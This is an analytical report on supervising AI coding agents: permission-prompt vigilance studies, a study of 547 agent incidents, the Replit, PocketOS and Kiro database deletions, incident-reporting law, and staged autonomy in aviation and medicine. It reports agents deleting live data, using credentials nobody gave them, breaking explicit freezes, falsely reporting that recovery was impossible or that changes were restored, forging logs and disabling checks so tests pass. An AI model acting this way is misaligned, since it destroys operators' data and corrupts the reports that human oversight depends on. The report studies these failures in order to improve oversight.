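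Interruptions per action could even fall with experience while interruptions per turn rise. Anthropic's later study found that a prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with the agent, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. The comparison is loose because the later study rated users' knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

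Part of the change may also come from which users stayed, since anyone who gave up after a bad experience is missing from the experienced group. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Some users may simply have found the setting that turns the prompts off.

Some evidence suggests that the extra trust is justified. At Anthropic, people stepped in 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In Anthropic's study of expertise, sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. So the people who got more actions out of each prompt also got better results. However, a model rated both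 expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert.

In the Stanford data, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when agents wrote practically all the code in a change, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it themselves. The projects may differ in other ways, but code written almost entirely by agents does not seem to need less checking.

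The best evidence that vigilance fades comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. So Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

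The testers had no real system at risk, so someone protecting their own database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the experiment to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for a catch rate as low as 13.6%. At that rate, someone who reviews 200 commands a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, would stop a dangerous command about every 37 days and approve about six other dangerous ones in the meantime.

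People look more closely at some requests. In the same Anthropic data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings.

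Of the 203 developers in that survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types, although well-judged trust would mean checking more where mistakes do more harm. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

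The responses are self-reported. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding most of the others because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

In the survey, 63% of developers said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, while in the logs, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the approval prompts switched off. These figures can both be true, and the larger gap is between how often developers require approval and how often they read the request.

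Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, over half of them in Sweden and Brazil. Practitioners said their scrutiny depends on trust and the task's importance, but also on time pressure. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool that learns from past approvals could learn its user's carelessness. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

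Vigilance probably does fade within a long session. Whether it keeps fading over months is much less clear, because justified trust and fading vigilance produce the same logs until something goes wrong. These measurements could separate them:

| Measurement | If trust is justified | If vigilance fades |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands that users catch, by months of experience | Steady or rising | Falling |
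| Actions that users stop reviewing | Mostly those that are easy to undo | All kinds |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 unreviewed ones, with the same model | Steady or falling | Rising, as riskier actions go unreviewed |
| Reviewing after a failure | Closer for that kind of action, and it stays closer | Closer for everything, then back to normal |

A company could collect most of this data from its own agents if it recorded what they did and who approved it. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

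## Incidents caused by agents on live systems

Few developers log what their agents do, so most public evidence of harm comes from complaints. Many are posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site where each project keeps a public list of problems, called issues. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 cases in which an agent caused harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

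### From 16,586 complaints to 547 incidents

The researchers began with 19 systems and dropped six whose users mostly complained about buttons, installation and connections. For the other 13, three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, which left 789 issues. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, leaving 547. The researchers prioritised avoiding false alarms over finding every case, so the true number of incidents reported for these systems is probably higher.

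One researcher drafted labels from published research and 118 of the issues, then trained two others to use them. On 69 further issues, the two trainees agreed almost perfectly with the first researcher. This shows that the three applied the labels consistently, but the labels could still be wrong because all three were reading the same one-sided complaints.

An incident can have several labels, so the shares overlap:

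| What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40% |
| Destroyed data, code or files without permission | 134 | 25% |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 | 18% |
| Lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the work | 89 | 16% |
| Claimed to have done something it had not done | 86 | 16% |
| Forged evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 10% |

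Users lost data in 170 incidents, and 101 involved a security breach. Over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, the tasks closest to running live infrastructure.

A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database priced for large companies at $375 a month, duplicated several other services, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

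Al Hasan and Biswas scored severity from 1 to 5, combining the damage with the effort of repairing it. A 5 (critical) means immediate and irreversible harm, and a 4 (high) means severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to undo. A 3 covers hidden damage, such as when an agent makes a failing test pass by disabling a security check. The lowest two scores cover code that is hard to maintain or badly styled. The researchers scored 150 incidents as critical and 176 as high, which together make 326, or nearly 60% of the incidents.

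"Critical" covers a wide range here. The $2,400 bill scored 5, and so did the deletion of 3,421 lines of working code, which a developer can often restore from an earlier version. Most operators would rank both well below the loss of a production database.

### Why complaints give no failure rate

The failure rate can't be calculated from these complaints because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 547 incidents would mean a rate of about 1 in 1,800 if there were a million sessions, or about 1 in 180,000 if there were 100 million. Unreported failures would make the rate higher by an unknown amount.

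Without a count of uses, it's also impossible to say which tasks are riskiest. Suppose exactly 65% of incidents arise in bug fixing and setup, and let s be the share of all agent work that those tasks make up. Their failure rate compared with that of other tasks is

(0.65 / s) ÷ (0.35 / (1 − s))

These tasks are almost three times as risky as the rest if s is 40%, but less than half as risky if s is 80%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate risk per task, but elsewhere they write as if they had, as when they conclude that write access makes a failure more likely.

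The evidence that write access makes a failure worse is somewhat better. About two-thirds of the incidents in bug fixing and setup were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half of those in documentation and optimisation. But this comparison assumes people are equally willing to report minor failures in every kind of work.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The monthly number of labelled failures roughly doubled between June and July 2025 and stayed high, but use of these tools was also growing. Failures in which an agent lost track of context fell from 22 in September to 7 in December and 5 in January 2026. Newer models with longer memories may explain the fall, but the researchers last opened the reports they cite on 7 January, so the January figure may cover only part of the month. The data don't cover the models of late 2026.

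Three other incidents produced enough public statements for a fairly detailed reconstruction.

### Replit deletes a live database during a freeze

Replit sells an agent that builds software from users' descriptions of what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. He declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and according to SaaStr's published account, he repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

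During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned no results. It then ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY.

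Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr admits it never imagined. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, which may explain its false answer about rollback better than an intent to mislead.

News reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". Fortune (2025) quotes it as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". When asked why it did something, a language model will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation is not a record of what happened inside it. The same agent had just given a confident but false account of the backups.

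Two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company was separating development databases from production databases. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation was soon in beta testing. Replit promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze.

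The separation appears to have lasted. As of 2026, Replit tells users that changes made during development don't directly modify a published app's live data. Users can also restore a production database to an earlier point, though according to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan have only seven days of history. Seven days would have been enough to recover Lemkin's data, but not to help a finance team that opens its report ten weeks later.

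### A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database. Its founder described the events the next day, before anyone had recovered the data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*):

1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It met a login that did not match.
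2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The founder had created the token to manage the company's web addresses.
4. It sent a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface (API), which asked for no confirmation.
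5. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The founder, Crane, and the host, Railway, disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. The token in this incident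 covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

Narrower tokens existed, and PocketOS did not know it was holding the broadest kind. Crane is wrong that tokens cannot be limited by environment or resource, but seems to be right that they cannot be limited by operation, because none of the three token types restricts which commands it can run. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. PocketOS's web addresses presumably pointed at its production service, so even a token limited to that environment could have managed the addresses and still deleted the production volume.

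The accounts of the backups also conflict. Crane quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry, reports that all the backups were lost. Railway says that it also keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site, and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in its control panel. Railway recovered everything. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed on Sunday that he had the data back.

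Railway must be right that another copy existed, because the data came back. Crane's account describes what PocketOS could restore by itself, which was a backup from January. A backup that the customer can't see or use is still worth having, but this one did not help anyone at a rental desk on Saturday.

Reaching the right person at Railway took longer than restoring the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane had publicly alerted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether recovery was possible.

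Before the incident, Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. The API now waits 48 hours too, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. The company says it will make the scope of each token clearer.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, so that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because Railway already had this server and the agent instead used the ordinary API with a token it found on disk. The server restricts only the agents that connect through it, so operators also have to find and remove the old credentials.

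### Amazon's Kiro and a disputed outage

In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to a large part of the internet. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without stepping in, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

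Amazon published a rebuttal describing an "extremely limited" event that affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. It blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that was too broad, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

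These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro was involved, that it deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources seem to accept that the access settings were wrong. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it was using its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

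The sharpest disagreement is over a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", while Gizmodo reports that it did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. Both could be true if the agent broke something internal.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also wrote an internal review but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the role allowed, whether Kiro showed anyone its plan, or how the engineers restored the service. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the tool, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The two sides largely agree about the access settings, but the case is weak evidence about anything else.

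### Old mistakes and new ones

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Building an app, during a freeze | Routine work in staging | Resolving a fault, reportedly |
| What let the damage happen | One database for development and live use | An account-wide token in a file | A role with too much access |
| Recovery | Rollback, which the agent had called impossible | Host restored the data after more than 30 hours | Details not public |
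| Main change | Separate databases | 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Mandatory peer review |

Everything in the second row would have been familiar to an engineer twenty years ago. People have always deleted production databases by mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, erased the data on the live database server, thinking it was the standby. Several of the company's backup methods were not working, and it lost about six hours of data. Separate environments, narrow permissions and tested backups were the standard advice then and still are.

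The agent got from a failed login to a deletion faster than a person would have, with no colleague to consult and no pause to reconsider. The speed of the deletions themselves was not new, since a person who pasted the same command into a terminal would have wiped PocketOS's volume just as fast.

Three features seem to be new, at least in degree. The first is that agents search for credentials nobody gave them, as the PocketOS agent did. Something similar happened in one of the 547 incidents, where an agent met an authorisation error, searched the developer's computer for passwords, and used the ones it found in a command that exposed them in an outside service's logs. Engineers also borrow credentials, but they generally know whose they are and that they shouldn't use them.

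The Replit agent also gave its user false information about the damage. Operators need accurate reports most in the minutes after a failure, and Lemkin could easily have given up on data that still existed. In another of the 547 incidents, an agent changed a configuration file against instructions, claimed to have restored it, and falsely reported that no differences remained. Blameless reviews are meant to reduce the fear of blame that might lead an engineer to hide a mistake, but they can't have that effect on an agent.

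The third is that agents broke clear instructions they had received and sometimes repeated back. A code freeze works among engineers because most of them obey it, and those who don't may lose their jobs. A written rule only makes an agent less likely to take the forbidden action, but Replit, PocketOS and many of the developers on GitHub treated such a rule as if it made the action impossible.

### Did the model err, or were the permissions wrong?

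At Replit and PocketOS, the agents' judgment and their access were both at fault. A careful engineer with the same access would almost certainly not have deleted either database, and the agents could not have deleted them without that access. For an operator, it is therefore more useful to ask which problem to fix first than which was the real cause.

Amazon's argument is that a misconfigured role can cause the same trouble with any tool. That is true, but it leaves out how often the trouble happens. A spare permission does no harm until someone uses it, so the rate of harm is roughly

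(share of tasks done with a dangerous spare permission) × (chance that whoever does the task misuses it)

Suppose one task in 20 carries such a permission, and engineers misuse it in one of every 100,000 tasks that carry it, while agents misuse it in one of every 1,000. At 200 tasks a day, engineers would cause an accident about every 27 years and agents about every 100 days. The figures are invented, but they show how a company could run with sloppy permissions for decades and then find them suddenly dangerous, although nobody has changed a setting. Crane made a similar point when he told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop."

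Halving either of the formula's two factors halves the harm, but permissions are much easier to check. An operator can use a token to try to delete a test volume, and a refusal shows that the token doesn't permit that command. By the rule of three, showing that an agent rarely misuses its access can take tens of thousands of changes without misuse, and the count may have to start again with a new model. This difference is the best reason to fix the permissions first, even if the model was more at fault.

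Fixing permissions has limits too. The operator has to check every credential the agent could find, not just the ones it was given. Some jobs also need dangerous access. An agent that frees disk space has to be able to delete something, and permission settings can't show it that finance reads the old orders. For those jobs, the agent's judgement and the ability to undo its actions matter a lot.

The larger study doesn't settle the question either. In 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas judged whether the model or the software around it was at fault, and they blamed the model in nine. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. They also name an agent's failure to prioritize its instructions as the most common contributing factor, in 244 of the 547 incidents. But they inferred this from complaints that rarely include a record of what the agent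 did, and sometimes from the agent's own apology.

Most of the published changes in the three cases limit access or make recovery easier, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Railway could not retrain Claude, so it fixed what it controlled. When PocketOS got its data back, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement, though they may have changed their products without announcing it.

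### How far the lessons spread

In July 2025, Replit learned that an agent doing development work must not be able to reach live data. Nine months later, a different agent doing staging work at another host did reach live data. Replit's fix protected its own customers. The published story seems to have done little to protect anyone else, though companies that quietly changed their settings after reading it would not appear in the news.

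The lesson had not even spread within Railway. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours because the company knew that people delete things by mistake, but nobody had added the delay to the old API route, which was built for scripts. Much of the work of spreading a lesson is probably searching for every other place where the same mistake is possible.

Railway's public review, published four days after the deletion, lists the exact command, the kind of token and the missing delay, so another host could check its own service against it in an afternoon. But Railway was replying to a furious post with more than 6.8 million views. A company whose agent does damage in private doesn't face that pressure and can follow Amazon's example of keeping the review internal. Airlines partly solved this problem with confidential reports and limited immunity, which agent operators don't have. Outside investigations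 are another option. The evaluator METR published one in August 2026 after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Incident databases keep a record after news coverage ends. The best known, the AI Incident Database, groups press reports by event. Its entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, gives the right date, mentions the broad token and notes the recovery, so it is more accurate than the three headlines it links to. However, a program classified the incident, with "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Anyone who counts causes across the database will therefore count PocketOS as a failure of the model, with no sign that the permissions played a part.

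The same entry does little to help readers find a pattern. Its list of similar incidents, which software picks by comparing text, includes a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 but not the Replit incident, which is also in the database, as number 1152, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. An operator would learn more from entries that recorded what access the agent had, who approved the action, whether the backup worked and how long detection took.

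Databases built on news reports also contain the errors in those reports. The OECD's monitor still lists significant data loss, and Leib's article calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", though the companies are separate. Near misses hardly ever appear in the news, so such databases will contain very few of them.

### Would anyone have to report a deleted database?

Laws can require companies to make reports they would rather not make, as a British law did for boiler explosions in 1882. California and the European Union now have such laws for AI, but their thresholds exclude nearly all the incidents described here.

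California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

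- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The PocketOS incident was far below this threshold. The Replit agent's false statement about rollback would not count either, since it misled a customer rather than the model's developer. This law also places the duty to report on the company that made the model, so PocketOS, Cursor and Railway would not have had to report anything, however great the damage. From 2027 the state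 will publish an anonymous annual summary, which may be too general to help an operator change a procedure.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models (the law presumes a model is one of these if more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training) have had to report such incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have a similar duty, normally with a deadline of 15 days, or two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Their duty depends on the high-risk rules, which have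 been postponed and may not apply until December 2027.

The European definition would clearly cover an agent damaging a power company's control systems beyond repair. A lawyer could perhaps argue that deleting a business database is serious harm to property, but the argument would be weak for data that was recovered within two days. The incident involving the online shop's old orders would not qualify under either law.

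Privacy law is more likely to apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data, even if no outsider sees it. The organisation responsible must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Replit's database held records of named executives, and PocketOS's held the bookings of people who rented cars. A European company in either position might well have had to report the deletion. The report would have to describe the data, the number of people affected and the steps taken to repair the damage, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether an agent caused the deletion or what permissions the agent had.

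## Widening permission as the operating record grows

A failure on a live system can help an operator find what to fix, but not decide how much an agent should do alone. Staged permission bases that decision on the operating record. US aviation regulators have run such a scheme since the 1980s, Utah is trying one for prescriptions written by AI, and Microsoft has one for agents that repair its cloud network.

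### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but the crew then has to divert to an airport. For decades, US rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their slower one-engine speed. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) dates the limit to 1953. The limit also covered aircraft with three engines until regulators exempted them in 1964.

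As engines became more reliable, airlines wanted to fly twin-engine planes across the Atlantic. The limit rose in steps to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in June 1985 and 180 minutes in December 1988, according to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

Both the aircraft and the airline needed approval. Each combination of aircraft type and engine normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service (one engine running for one hour is one engine-hour). The highest acceptable rate of in-flight engine shutdowns was about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit and about 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. If the rate was between those two figures, the manufacturer also had to list corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. The airline needed 12 months' experience with that aircraft and engine before flying under the 120-minute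 limit, and another 12 months under that limit before moving to 180 minutes, though the FAA could accept less.

The thresholds make sense once one works out the chance of losing both engines. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is

2 × 8 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴

or about 1 in 3,100. If the nearest airport is then three hours away, the chance that the other engine stops on the way there is

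3 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 6 × 10⁻⁵

If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2 in 100 million flights. The real figure should be lower because an aircraft is three hours from an airport for only part of its flight, although the extra work for the remaining engine could raise it. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the result to a quarter, since both probabilities are proportional to that rate. The 2007 rule limited the shutdown rate to 0.01 for aircraft types approved to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

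No airline could show by counting flights that the risk of a double engine failure was as low as 2 in 100 million, because by the rule of three that would take 150 million flights without one. In 2004, twin-engine aircraft made a little over 1,000 of these extended flights a day worldwide, so this would have taken about 400 years. Regulators instead counted single-engine shutdowns, which are fairly common and usually harmless, and used them to calculate the risk of a double failure. Even the shutdown rate is uncertain. An aircraft type exactly at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have about five in 250,000 engine-hours, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.006 to 0.047.

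### Three engines and one mistake

Multiplying the two engines' chances of failure is correct only if the engines fail for unrelated reasons. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, had three engines, so the 60-minute limit did not apply.

NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA* gives the timeline. At 9:15 a light warned of low oil pressure in one engine, and the crew shut it down and turned back. The same warning then came on for the other two engines. The second engine stopped at 9:28 and the third at 9:33, leaving the aircraft without power. The crew restarted the first engine and, according to Aviation Safety Network, used it to land at 9:46 with nobody hurt.

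Each engine had a magnetic plug in its oil system. As a routine safety check, mechanics took the plugs out to look for metal particles, an early sign of trouble. This time they put the plugs back in all three engines without the rubber seals, and the oil leaked out.

If engines fail independently at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that all three stop within an hour is (2 × 10⁻⁵)³, or 1 in 125 trillion. Engines were less reliable in 1983, but even at ten times that rate the chance would be 1 in 125 billion. The real risk of losing all three depended on how often someone repeated the same mistake on every engine. The third engine stopped only 18 minutes after the first warning, so a twin-engine aircraft with the same fault could not have relied on its second engine for two or three hours.

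The sum needs an extra term for shared causes:

chance of losing both engines ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ + s

Here s is the chance that a single error disables both engines. If this happens on one flight in 10 million, the total risk is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and over four-fifths of it comes from s. Making each engine twice as reliable would reduce the total by only about 12%.

Eastern's records contained warnings. The NTSB found 12 earlier incidents of oil loss on this type of engine at the airline between September 1981 and May 1983. Eight led to the shutdown of one engine, and in three of those, mechanics had left the seals off the plug. Because the other engines had kept running, each incident could look like a small, isolated failure. The NTSB blamed Eastern's management for not recognising what the earlier incidents meant, and said that the FAA's inspectors had contributed by making the same mistake.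 Recognising the danger required sorting the shutdowns by cause, not just counting them, and asking what would happen if the same cause affected every engine at once.

The FAA's requirements for long twin-engine flights now limit "dual maintenance", which is work on the same system in both engines during one visit. This makes it harder for one mechanic to make the same mistake on both engines.

### How an airline loses permission

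The FAA tracks shutdowns as a 12-month average. In its example, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven shutdowns in a year and still meet a limit of 0.01. An airline with ten of the same aircraft would exceed the limit after one shutdown and stay above it for a year.

Small airlines would therefore exceed the limit fairly often by chance. An airline with a true rate of 0.005, half the 0.01 limit, would exceed it in about 31% of years if it had ten aircraft, but in only 3% if it had 100.

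For this reason, the FAA does not withdraw permission solely because the shutdown rate is high. The airline has to investigate every shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. If several shutdowns come from one cause, or from a wider problem in how the airline runs these flights, the FAA may shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval until the airline fixes the problem. This approach requires more judgement than an automatic limit, but it would have been a much better response to Eastern's three missing seals.

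Before 1985 the FAA thought that 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. The rate has since fallen to 0.01 or lower, and the agency credits its own requirements for much of the improvement. They probably helped, because manufacturers had to correct the causes of shutdowns to keep their approvals. But engines on larger aircraft, which the extra maintenance rules did not cover, improved too. Those aircraft may have benefited from work done for twins, or engines may have been improving anyway.

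### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. The rule of three shows what a perfect result in each would establish:

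| Stage | What a physician does | Error rate still plausible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Up to about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Up to about 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A single error among the first 100 patients would raise the first limit to about 4.7%.

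These limits apply only to errors that a physician can recognise from the prescription and the patient's answers. A physician approving a cream doesn't know whether it will cause a rash days later. Physicians may also become less careful after approving dozens of correct prescriptions, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts. The pilot could check whether physicians are still careful by planting a few wrong prescriptions.

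An error rate of up to 3% would be alarming for blood thinners, but it may be acceptable for mild creams that a patient can stop using. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the first 100 reviews do.

Checking a weekly sample is a good way to find common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20. If one prescription in 2,000 contains a serious mistake, the AI will make one about every ten weeks, and physicians will catch one in ten of them. On average, they would find the first after 100 weeks, but the pilot lasts only a year.

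The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds two useful conditions. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm, which gives it a reason to look for errors that reviewers miss. It must also keep its test and production systems separate where applicable. Replit lacked this separation when its agent deleted live data.

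An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both.

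In April 2026, while that pilot was still in its first stage, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for it to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The board also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it.

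Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the board's request the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal. The AI also has to show consistent safety before each new stage, and the state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. These safeguards address the immediate danger well, but the board's concern about refills without proper assessment applies mainly to the later stages, when a physician would review only some of them.

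Early results from the State of Utah show that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The AI was generally too cautious, and most of the disagreements carried mild risks. The state removed one drug from the list, a sensible way to narrow permission without stopping everything else. Comparing the AI with the normal level of disagreement between physicians is fairer than treating every disagreement as an error. But an average rate of agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes, and physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may tend to accept it.

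### Agents on Microsoft's cloud network

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair routers, switches and other equipment in the Azure network. They can have five levels of authority:

| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0, advisory | The agent suggests a repair and a person carries it out |
| 1, supervised | The agent carries out the repair after a person approves it |
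| 2, monitored | The agent acts alone and a person reviews the repair afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | The agent acts without a person in approved categories of incident |
| 4, self-improving | The agent can also revise its own procedures |

Utah's first two stages match levels 1 and 2. Its weekly samples fall somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

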